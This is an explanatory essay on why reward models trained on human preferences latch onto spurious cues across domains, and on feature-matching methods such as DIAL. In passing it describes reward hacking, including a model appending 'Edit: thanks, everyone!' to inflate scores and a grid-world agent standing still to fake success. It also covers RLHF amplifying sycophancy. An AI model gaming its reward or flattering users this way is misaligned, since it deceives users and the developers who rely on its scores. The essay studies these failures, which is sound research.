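# Does matching feature distributions recover the causal features behind human preferences?

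## Reward models, domains and spurious cues

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. They then use the scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The main attraction is that nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. But the comparisons don't record why people chose the answers they did. A reward model can therefore reproduce the choices quite well by scoring features that merely tend to accompany good answers, such as length or a confident tone. It then becomes unreliable when it has to score answers from a different domain, where those features are unrelated to quality or accompany worse answers.

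### From comparisons to a score

The usual recipe uses a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and assumes that a judge picks an item of strength p over one of strength q with probability p / (p + q). Neural networks are awkward to restrict to positive outputs, so the network instead produces scores r and s, which can be any real numbers, and the strengths are p = e^r and q = e^s. The probability then becomes σ(r − s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1.10 means 75% and 2.20 means 90%. People do not necessarily choose this way, and Lambert treats the formula as an approximation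 that often works.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. Write r(x, y⁺) for the score of the answer that won under prompt x, and r(x, y⁻) for the score of the one that lost. The loss on that comparison is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person in fact chose. Equal scores cost 0.69. If the winner leads by 2.20 the loss drops to 0.11, and if it trails by 2.20 the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes are the expensive ones.

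The network is normally a language model with a linear layer added. The language model processes the prompt and the answer and encodes them as a long vector at the last token. The linear layer turns this vector into the score. The vector's entries are the model's internal features, and training adjusts both these features and the linear layer's weights.

Developers use a trained reward model's score in one of two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, often over thousands of batches or more. Both methods move the output toward whatever raises the score. A small error in a reward model that only ranked finished answers would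 do limited damage, but reinforcement learning in effect searches for such errors, because it reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve their scores.

The typical errors of reward models are fairly well known. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) lists keywords, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and length among the things that reward models have scored highly regardless of quality. More data of the same kind does not fix these errors. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain why for direct preference optimization, a close relative of reward modelling that applies the same loss directly to the language model. They divide the features of an answer into core features, on which the preference depends, and spurious ones, on which it does not. Spurious features may gain weight because preferred answers have more of them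 on average than rejected ones, or because they correlate with core features and so inherit some of their predictive power. Both are properties of the distribution that the comparisons come from, so drawing more comparisons from it does not change them.

### Domains and missing labels

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a forum, a language or a pool of annotators. Researchers who study invariance call this an "environment". *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) splits the distribution of preference data into three parts: which prompts occur, which pairs of answers people compare, and which answer they choose from a given pair. Two domains can differ in any of these parts.

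Reddit's forums can serve as ready-made domains. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from 18 of them, with 385,000 comparisons on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other and still has more votes. A higher count for the earlier comment would prove little, since early comments collect votes just by being visible for longer. One large model trained on all 18 forums predicted 72 to 73% of unseen preferences. The team tells users to expect poor results from a model trained on one forum, such as cooking, and used on an unrelated one, such as cars. They also caution that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, and that voters see the current count and tend to follow it.

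In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts without asking raters, by recording which patches programmers merged, which papers conferences accepted and which jokes readers upvoted. They had to screen out features that were proxies for something outside the text, such as the time of day a post went up.

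In other cases, a developer has preference labels in one domain (the source) but only unlabeled prompts and answers in the domain where the model must work (the target). Wu and Choudhury (2025) describe this common problem in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. For example, English has large preference datasets, while many smaller languages have few or none. People can rate a short summary quickly, but a full-length essay takes time, and some material needs an expert. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model on ratings of short argument fragments and applied it to long student essays, where its scores correlated at 0.52 with the human ratings. A model with access to essay ratings reached 0.86.

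Such a gap may arise partly because the model has never seen an essay. A more serious possibility is that a feature that predicted preference in the source domain predicts the opposite in the target. Movva and colleagues found several such reversals across seven widely used datasets, after controlling for length. On Reddit, slang and informal language are associated with a win rate about 7 points higher, and a witty one-liner instead of advice with one about 3 points higher. Annotators in two other datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, disfavor both. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request is associated with a win rate 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing is associated with a win rate 14 points lower. Movva and colleagues describe these as correlations, and some are probably not spurious, since a joke may really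 please a Reddit reader and annoy a paid annotator. A change of sign between domains shows that a feature is unreliable for predicting preferences, but not whether the feature never influenced them or tastes differ between domains.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much accuracy reward models lose when a correlation in their training data is reversed. They took answers rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following, and defined the preferred answer by a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets in which the two ratings correlated to different degrees, and tested them on pairs where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on new pairs like those in training and 57.8% on the reversed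 ones. The training correlation doesn't account for all of that drop, because accuracy still fell from 69.3% to 64.5% when the correlation was zero. But the stronger correlation roughly doubled the gap, and this is almost impossible to detect from accuracy on familiar data. Both ratings were true causes of the preference here, so the models had only misjudged how much each one counts, and a cue with no influence on the preference can do more harm.

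### The edit-note example

The smallest example that shows this is an invented one with two features and three forums. Two answers to a question appear in random order. The vote, Y, is +1 if readers preferred the first answer and −1 if they preferred the second. X1 is +1 if the first answer is more accurate and −1 if the second is. Exactly one answer carries a note beginning "Edit:", which its writer added after the votes came in. X2 is +1 if that is the first answer and −1 if it is the second.

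Accuracy causes the preference, in the sense that changing which answer is more accurate, with all else fixed, would change some of the votes. Readers are imperfect judges, so X1 agrees with Y in 75% of pairs in every forum. The note arrives after the vote, so it depends on the vote but does not cause it. In forums A and B, winners usually come back to say thanks, so X2 agrees with Y in 90% of pairs in A and 80% in B. In forum C, losers usually come back to complain, so X2 agrees with Y in only 10%. Given the vote, the note is independent of accuracy.

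Notes like these appear in SNAP's *Reddit Pizza Requests*, a dataset from a Stanford research group. It contains 5,671 posts by people asking strangers for a free pizza, and the task is to predict who got one. Successful posters often added a line of thanks for the pizza, so the group also supplies a version of each text without such lines. The Stanford preference data leave out questions that their writers edited, but the published selection rules don't exclude edited answers.

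The probabilities for forums A and C follow by multiplication. The top left entry, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9.

| X1 (accuracy) | X2 (note) | A, Y = +1 | A, Y = −1 | C, Y = +1 | C, Y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.3375 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.1125 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.0375 | 0.1125 | 0.3375 | 0.0125 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.1125 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 0.3375 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.0125 | 0.3375 | 0.1125 | 0.0375 |

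X1 and X2 have the same individual distributions in both forums, since each is +1 half the time. Their joint distribution differs, because the more accurate answer is also the one with the note in 70% of pairs in A but only 30% in C. Anyone could calculate both percentages without seeing any votes.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study this joint distribution under the name "two-bit environments" in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, a critique of one of the invariance methods. They use a simplified image task in which the shape of a handwritten digit replaces accuracy and its colour replaces the note. They draw Y first and derive both features from it, whereas in the forums accuracy comes before the vote, but the joint distribution is the same.

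Now train a reward model on forum A in the ordinary way. The general name for this is empirical risk minimization (ERM): pool the training data, whatever domains they come from, and choose the model with the lowest average loss. With unlimited data from A, the Bradley-Terry loss has an exact solution. The score difference between the first answer and the second is

1.10 × X1 + 2.20 × X2,

where 1.10 is the logarithm of 0.75/0.25 and 2.20 the logarithm of 0.9/0.1. Being accurate earns an answer 1.10 points and carrying the note earns it 2.20. Whenever the two features disagree the note wins, so the model's prediction always equals X2. In forum A this is the right thing to do if the only aim is to predict votes: the model errs on 10% of pairs, against 25% for a model that looks at accuracy alone.

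In forum C the same model errs on 90% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its average loss rises from 0.28 in A to 1.70 in C, where a model that scored both answers equally would have a loss of 0.69 and the accuracy-only model 0.56. The model does worst on pairs where the less accurate answer won and its writer did not complain, which make up 22.5% of C. On these pairs it assigns 96% probability to the answer that lost.

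Adding forum B to the training data hardly helps. If A and B contribute equally, the note agrees with the vote in 85% of the pooled pairs, and its weight falls from 2.20 to 1.73, still above the weight on accuracy. Kamath and colleagues report the same failure for this pair of training domains with a squared-error loss. In their result, 90% of predictions in C are wrong, and the loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a constant prediction of zero. Labels from C would change the outcome, but C is the target domain and has none. If they were available and all three forums contributed equally, the note would agree with the vote in 60% of pairs, its weight would drop to 0.41, and the model's predictions would follow accuracy instead.

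If best-of-N sampling uses the reward model from forum A to choose between an accurate answer without a note and an inaccurate one with a note, it returns the inaccurate one. Under reinforcement learning, the easiest way for a language model to raise its score is to end every answer with "Edit: thanks, everyone!", which takes no knowledge of the subject.

In all three forums, the note predicts preferences better than accuracy does, so ordinary training is not overlooking a better predictor. Even in C, a model trained on labels from C would do best by reversing the note's prediction, and would err on just 10% of pairs. Accuracy's advantage is that it matches preferences 75% of the time in every forum, while the note's rate moves from 90% to 80% to 10%. A loss averaged over one pool of data does not reward this stability.

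Could another way of training identify accuracy without anyone naming it in advance, and what data would it need? One family of methods uses unlabelled data from the target domain and trains the model's internal features to look alike across the source and target domains. The other needs labels from several domains, such as A and B, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

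## What it means for a feature to cause a preference

In the edit-note example, accuracy causes the vote and the note does not, because the example was set up that way. With real preference data, researchers have to define what it means to change a property of an answer, then test whether changing it changes people's choices. Some properties that pass this test are ones few developers would want a reward model to learn.

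### Changing one property of an answer

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a comparison like a drug trial, in which the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the choice is the outcome. Let L(x; y, y′) be the choice a given person would make between answers y and y′ to prompt x, with 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Each person has a potential outcome L for every pair they could be shown, but the dataset contains only the outcome for the pair they saw. Now let y* be a version of y that differs in only one property, say length. If L(x; y, y′) and L(x; y*, y′) differ for some people, length is a causal feature.

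The condition "in nothing else" is hard to meet. An editor can lengthen an answer by padding it or by adding examples, and these edits may have opposite effects on readers, so "the effect of length" has no single value until the edit is specified. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar case, in which shoppers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" changes only the sentiment of the review. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. Sentiment then affects the votes through the detail, even if the cheerful words themselves have no effect. In that case, under the strict definition that holds all else fixed, detail would be a causal feature and sentiment would not.

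Veitch and colleagues' own definition concerns the model's predictions, where the one above concerns people's choices. Let Z be some information that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the predictor f returns the same output for any two such versions of a text:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whatever z and z′ are,

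except perhaps in cases with probability zero. For a reward model, f is the score, and Z might be whether the answer flatters the user. The reward model from forum A fails this condition for the note, since moving the note from one answer to the other shifts the score difference by 4.40.

The definition does not require Z to be irrelevant to the label. Someone has to choose Z, and Veitch and colleagues call which dependencies are spurious "a problem-specific judgement". A developer can therefore train a model to be invariant to length even if length affects annotators' choices, but the model will predict those choices somewhat less well.

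Ordinary data cannot confirm that a model has the property, because they never contain both X(z) and X(z′). Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions, testable with ordinary data, that every invariant predictor must satisfy, but a predictor can satisfy them without being invariant. For example, suppose flattery raised the score of half the answers from 0 to 1 and lowered the score of the other half from 1 to 0. The distribution of scores would be the same with and without flattery, even though flattery changed every score.

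### Causes, reasons and reliable predictors

"People prefer longer answers" can mean that length changes what annotators choose, that annotators would on reflection call length a good reason for their choice, or that longer answers win in every dataset anyone has checked. An experiment can settle the first claim. The second is about what people value, and they may disagree. The third is a statistical regularity that could hold even if length influenced no one.

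Any of these can be true without the others. If the note and the vote agreed 90% of the time in forum B, as they do in forum A, the note would be a stable predictor across both labeled forums without causing the vote. An annotator may value correct proofs but be unable to spot the error in the fourth line, in which case correctness is a reason they endorse but has no effect on their label. The jokes affect the label in both places, but they please Reddit readers and annoy paid annotators, so they don't reliably predict a higher or lower rating.

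Movva and colleagues found a harder case in Community Alignment, a dataset of value-laden conversations, where answers that emphasize sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. After looking at the examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning. If Movva and colleagues are right, the annotators were penalizing irrelevance, which most people would endorse. A reward model can easily learn to penalize sustainability instead, and would then give low scores to good answers to questions about the environment.

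Annotators' stated reasons are only partial evidence of what caused their preferences. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote short explanations of their choices. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features their method found most active in each response pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is decent evidence that the features mean something to people. But about 40% of explanations matched none of the four active features, and annotators may be mistaken about what caused their choices.

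### What sways annotators

Length and flattery are the standard examples of biases that annotators pass on to reward models, though experiments support a more complicated account, at least for length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to carrying out the intervention in the definition. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so both versions bore the marks of machine editing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

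People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. So padding and jargon did influence people, but mostly by putting them off. With only about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human figures could be off by ten points either way, which is too little to explain the gaps between people and the models.

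Jargon also shows how far a correlation can be from an effect. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when exactly one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in natural data are mixed with other things, whereas an edit isolates them and makes them more noticeable. The audience may also matter, because the study's instructions asked for wording suited to technically proficient readers, while the judges were members of the public recruited online.

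For lists, by contrast, the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Movva and colleagues also found that headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher in votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), after controlling for length. The vote data are only correlational, but together with the edited pairs they make it likely that formatting affects how people vote. It is less clear whether this is a bias, since a list may be easier to use. In Community Alignment, lists beat paragraphs by a wide margin overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, and a reward model that gives each response the same score for everyone will still favor lists for them.

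In a 2023 study of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues suggested that human preference data reward agreement with the user, but the evidence at the time was mostly observational. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since reported randomized experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their conduct. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

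Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They were also 25 to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Because participants were randomly assigned to replies, the affirmation must have caused the higher ratings. Participants rated single replies rather than choosing between two, but the effect would be unlikely to vanish in a side-by-side comparison.

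The flattering rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did not have this effect, since people chose them about half the time. The results probably differ because those rewrites mirrored the user's language on questions such as whether modern art is lazy, while Cheng and colleagues changed the verdict on the participant's own behavior. In one of their experiments they also varied the tone, and a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on quality ratings. People seem to reward being told they are right more than being complimented.

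Many participants would probably not endorse this on reflection, because people usually ask for advice to get an outside view. But they did not notice that they had failed to get one, and often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Whether the votes against refusals on LMArena were mistakes depends on whose reflection counts. Some of these votes were against refusals of toxic requests, and many voters would presumably stand by their choices. Movva and colleagues treated the votes as mistakes from a developer's point of view and reversed the labels on 1,000 of the clearest examples. Training a reward model on the relabeled data raised its score on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The original labels had recorded the voters' preferences well enough, but those preferences differed from what the developers wanted.

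A method that perfectly recovered the causes of preference labels would therefore remove only some of what people call bias. It would stop a reward model from scoring answers higher for padding and jargon that readers dislike. But the model would still score answers higher for affirming users' bad behavior or complying with toxic requests, because these features do cause people to choose an answer. To remove them, developers would have to decide that they should not count, then train against them by name or on edited answers.

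Even a small bias of this kind in the reward model matters because reinforcement learning can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the usual form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Here r is the score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones.

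Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the agreeing answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model agrees half the time and nothing else affects the score, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 60%, matching the annotators. Training with β = 5 raises it to 88%. Best-of-N sampling with four answers gives 94%, because the system returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four agrees. Shapira and colleagues also point out that if the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, there is almost nothing to amplify. In their experiments, score gaps in favor of agreement were common, and these gaps shifted behavior in every configuration they tried.

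### When preference data identify causes

Most preference data come from people going about their business, without anyone editing answers one property at a time. Can such data reveal causes at all? Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard conditions from causal inference:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the potential outcome for the pair that the person actually saw.
- **No unobserved confounding.** L(x; y, y′) is statistically independent of which prompt and answers the person received.
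- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Under these conditions, the average of L(x; y, y′) over the population equals the average recorded label among people who saw x, y and y′. Independence means that people who saw this pair do not differ in their potential choices from those who did not. Positivity guarantees that some people saw the pair, and consistency means that their recorded labels equal their potential outcomes. The Bradley-Terry formula then expresses the average in terms of the difference between two scores.

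Positivity is unrealistic for text because almost no possible answer appears in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. The first is that some set of features captures everything about a text that affects people's scores. The second is that every combination of those features' values has some chance of occurring. An analyst can then use the scores of seen answers to estimate the score of an unseen answer with the same features. To isolate the effect of one feature, the analyst can compare pairs of answers that differ only in that feature and average over the values of the others.

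Both assumptions are shaky in practice. Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter, and a model that has to discover them may pick up spurious cues or miss a real cause. Some combinations of features are also naturally rare, such as an answer that is both complete and very short. Even a moderate correlation between two features makes their relative weight harder to estimate. An answer that is better on both wins however much each feature counts, so only pairs where each answer is better on one feature provide information about the relative weight. For normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% for uncorrelated features and 14% at a correlation of 0.9. In UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the truthfulness experiment described earlier, the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63, which would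 leave about 28%.

Confounding arises when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward jargon in answers to medical questions, whoever is asking.

They measured this damage on HH-RLHF, which has one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. A version with synthetic labels adds the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgments on the helpfulness prompts. This let them vary the share of training examples in which the prompt type matches the judge's objective. A share of 100% reproduces the original dataset, and 50% is what random assignment would give. Every model had access to each judge's objective, which real reward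 models usually lack. The plain model received it as an extra input. The adversarial model had a separate scoring layer for each objective, and its training penalized internal features from which a second network could predict the objective.

| Prompt type matches objective in training | Plain model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |
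| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |

Adversarial training could not make up for a complete lack of mismatched pairs. Without any in the training data, both models did little better than chance on mismatched test pairs, although they scored 64.1% and 68.4% on matched ones. The adversarial penalty was slightly harmful in that case, but once some mismatched pairs were available, the adversarial model beat the plain one by up to 4.6 points. The penalty accounted for 2.7 of those points and the separate scoring layers for the rest. Better data helped more, with the change from a 100% match to random assignment raising the adversarial model's accuracy by 10.2 points.

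Researchers who train simulated agents met the same problem earlier. Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied it in 2022 as "causal confusion" in reward learning. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) use "reward confusion" to describe cases where the true reward depends on one feature, but the learned reward depends on a second feature that correlates with the first in the training data. They built six small grid worlds to provoke it. In one, an agent fetches a key, and most keys in training are yellow. In three others, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a reliable sign of success.

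The water tasks are more instructive because the world is the same in training and testing. A new agent trained on the reward model discovers that it can calm the water by standing still anywhere. Reinforcement learning thus creates situations in which the correlation fails, even without a change of domain.

Chen and colleagues compared standard preference learning with a method that picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. A person then places that recording in a single ordered list, so each placement implies many comparisons. In a water task with lava in the way, the average true reward was 8.70 with the standard method and 17.65 with theirs. The standard method's results varied greatly across its five runs, depending on whether the reward model learned the wrong goal. On another task, going to a particular door, every method did badly. With only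 five runs per method, the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak, as they acknowledge, and they kept the simulated judges' errors low.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend similar changes to how preference data for language models is collected. They would assign prompts to annotators at random, choose comparisons where the model is least certain, and generate pairs of answers that differ in one feature. They would also ask annotators for their reasons, although the people who called a flattering chatbot "objective" would have given misleading ones. Pairs that differ in one feature avoid this problem if a language model can change that feature without changing the others.

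Such data are expensive, and collecting them in the target domain would abandon the premise that the developer has no labels there. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Weaker conditions may be enough when the data come from several environments.

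## Matching feature distributions across domains: the method and its results on preference data

Marginal matching needs preference labels only from the source domain. While the network learns to predict these labels, training also adjusts its internal features until they have the same overall distribution in the source data and in unlabeled answers from the target domain. The hope is that this removes features peculiar to English, or to short texts, and keeps those that reflect what people care about in every domain. Wu and Choudhury base their reward model on this hope, writing that human preferences "convey domain-agnostic concepts".

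### Training against a domain classifier

The method comes from image and text classification. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) divides a network into three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a vector of features. A label predictor uses these features to predict the label, and learns from source examples only. A domain classifier uses the same features to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. It can learn from both domains because the developer knows which dataset each input came from.

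The three parts share one objective:

E = (label loss on source) − λ × (domain loss on source + domain loss on target).

Each loss is an average over examples, and λ sets the weight given to matching. The feature extractor and the label predictor are trained to minimize E, while the domain classifier is trained to maximize it, which is equivalent to minimizing its own loss. Training therefore changes the features to make labels easier to predict and domains harder to tell apart. If the matching succeeds completely, the best available domain classifier does no better than chance.

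In practice this takes one extra component, the gradient reversal layer, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). It sits between the features and the domain classifier and passes the features on unchanged. When the training algorithm works backward through the network to compute how each weight should change, the layer flips the sign of the gradient coming from the domain classifier. An ordinary training step then improves the domain classifier and makes the features less useful to it.

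Ganin and colleagues demonstrate the effect on 300 points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target data are the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. A plain network with 15 hidden units classifies the source points correctly but misclassifies some of the rotated ones. With adversarial training, the same network classifies all the points in both sets correctly. This case is favorable because the rotation moves the points without changing their labels.

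*Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) gives an idea of how well features match after such training, using images from Amazon and from a webcam. A domain classifier could tell the two sets apart 99% of the time from a network's ordinary features, but only 56% of the time after the network was trained to confuse the domains. Ganin and colleagues convert a domain classifier's error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. By that measure, training reduced the distance between the two sets of images from 1.96 to 0.24.

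### Two other distances

Another way to compare two distributions is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) present in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. For distributions P and Q it is

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of [average of f under P − average of f under Q],

where f can be any function in a limited set of smooth functions (the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). If even the most revealing smooth function has the same average in both domains, and the set of functions is rich enough, the distributions are identical. Nobody has to search for f, because a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, gives the answer directly. As *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out, the estimate of MMD² is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

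*Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) uses the simplest version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average feature vectors in the source and the target. It adds λ × MMD² to the label loss. The matching has no effect if λ is too small, but too large a λ pulls all the points close together, which matches the domains and makes the features useless. The paper sets λ to 0.25.

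The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

W₁(P, Q) = min over all ways of pairing P with Q of [average distance between paired points].

A standard theorem gives an equivalent formula that a neural network can approximate:

W₁(P, Q) = max over f with slope at most 1 of [average of f under P − average of f under Q].

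*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the domain classifier with a network called a critic, which serves as f, to get a more useful training signal. Suppose a feature equals 0 for all source examples and 10 for all target examples. Moving the target examples to 9 reduces the Wasserstein distance from 10 to 9, so training receives a clear signal about which way to move them. A domain classifier separates the two groups perfectly in both cases, and it provides almost no signal once its predictions are certain.

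Forums A and C in the edit-note example show how the three distances differ. The four combinations of X1 (accuracy) and X2 (note) form the corners of a square with sides of length 2. A has 35% of its pairs at each of the two corners where accuracy and the note agree, and 15% at each of the others. C has the reverse. Turning A into C means moving 40% of the probability along one side of the square, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The best domain classifier predicts A whenever the more accurate answer has the note. It is wrong 30% of the time, so the distance based on it, 2(1 − 2 × 0.3), is also 0.8. But the simple MMD of Tzeng and colleagues is 0, because X1 and X2 both average 0 in both forums. Detecting the difference would require a richer kernel that includes the product of X1 and X2. For either feature on its own, all three distances are 0.

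### A reward model with a critic

In January 2025, Wu and Choudhury applied the Wasserstein version to reward models and called the result DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language). They replace the layer that predicts the next word in Gemma-2b, a small open language model from Google, with two heads. Each head receives the model's 2,048 features for a prompt x and an answer y. The reward head is the usual linear layer that produces the score r(x, y). The critic head is a small network that produces another number, d(x, y), used only during training.

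The critic's objective is the gap between its average outputs in the two domains:

L_wd = average of d over source answers − average of d over target answers.

If the critic's slope never exceeds 1, the largest possible value of this gap is the Wasserstein distance between the two feature distributions. Without a limit on the slope, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely just by scaling up its outputs. A gradient penalty discourages this:

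L_grad = average of (‖∇d‖ − 1)².

Here ‖∇d‖ is the slope of the critic's output, and the average covers source features, target features and random points on the lines between them. The critic's weights ψ and the language model's weights θ then play a minimax game,

min over θ, max over ψ: L_wd − λ_gp L_grad,

with λ_gp set to 1. The critic looks for the function that best separates the domains, and the language model changes its features to close the gap that the critic has found. At equilibrium, the critic can no longer distinguish the domains.

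The preference loss stops the language model from closing the gap by simply giving every answer the same features. It is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over source comparisons only.

A training batch typically contains four labeled examples from the source and four unlabeled ones from the target. Training on it proceeds in this order:

1. With the language model frozen, the critic's weights change to widen the gap L_wd, subject to the gradient penalty. The settings allow three such critic steps.
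2. With the critic frozen, the language model's weights change to narrow the gap. The distance has a weight of only 0.01 compared with the preference loss.
3. The reward head and the language model change together to lower the preference loss.

The critic receives the preferred and rejected source answers mixed together, because the target answers have no preference labels. DIAL therefore performs marginal matching in the strict sense, and its critic does not check whether preferred answers in one domain end up near preferred answers in the other. As evidence that this can still happen, Wu and Choudhury present a two-dimensional map of the features for English and Korean legal questions. Before training, the two languages form separate clouds, each with preferred and rejected answers mixed together. Ordinary training separates preferred from rejected answers in English but not in Korean.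 DIAL brings the languages together and separates preferred from rejected answers in both.

### Four kinds of shift

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four tasks. Their main baseline was an ordinary reward model trained on the source labels. Two other baselines added a second training task to this model: one generated the preferred source answers, and the other predicted the next word in target text. As an upper bound, they trained reward models on labels from the target domain. They trained each reward model with three random seeds.

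| Source → target | Source labels only | Better text-prediction baseline | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.62 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal rewrites → original posts | 0.671 | 0.65 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten safety examples → full dataset | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Argument fragments → essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first three rows give accuracy on pairs of answers, where guessing would score 0.5. The last row gives Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the scores rank the essays in the same order as the human ratings.

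For the language task, Wu and Choudhury took three forums from the Stanford Human Preferences data (legal advice, science questions and simple explanations) and used a translation model to translate them into three target languages. DIAL beat the ordinary reward model in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. Its effect ranged from a gain of 8 points on legal questions in Korean to a loss of 1 point on simple explanations in Chinese, where the ordinary model already did as well as one trained on votes in the target language. On average, DIAL did about as well as if it had been trained on such votes. In a further test with the Korean legal questions, with the total amount of data fixed, DIAL did best when about 40% of the data was unlabeled target data and 60% was labeled source data.

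The second task used the same forums. A larger Gemma model rewrote the posts in formal English to create the source domain, and the original posts, with their slang and spelling mistakes, were the target.

These results are impressive for a method that uses no target labels, but in both tasks the target is a rewording of the source with the same votes. Any cue that predicted votes in English predicts them equally well in Korean if it survives translation. If thank-you notes had helped the English model, they would have helped the Korean one too. The tests therefore show that DIAL can transfer preferences to a new wording, but not whether it relies on causes or spurious cues, because it would score well either way.

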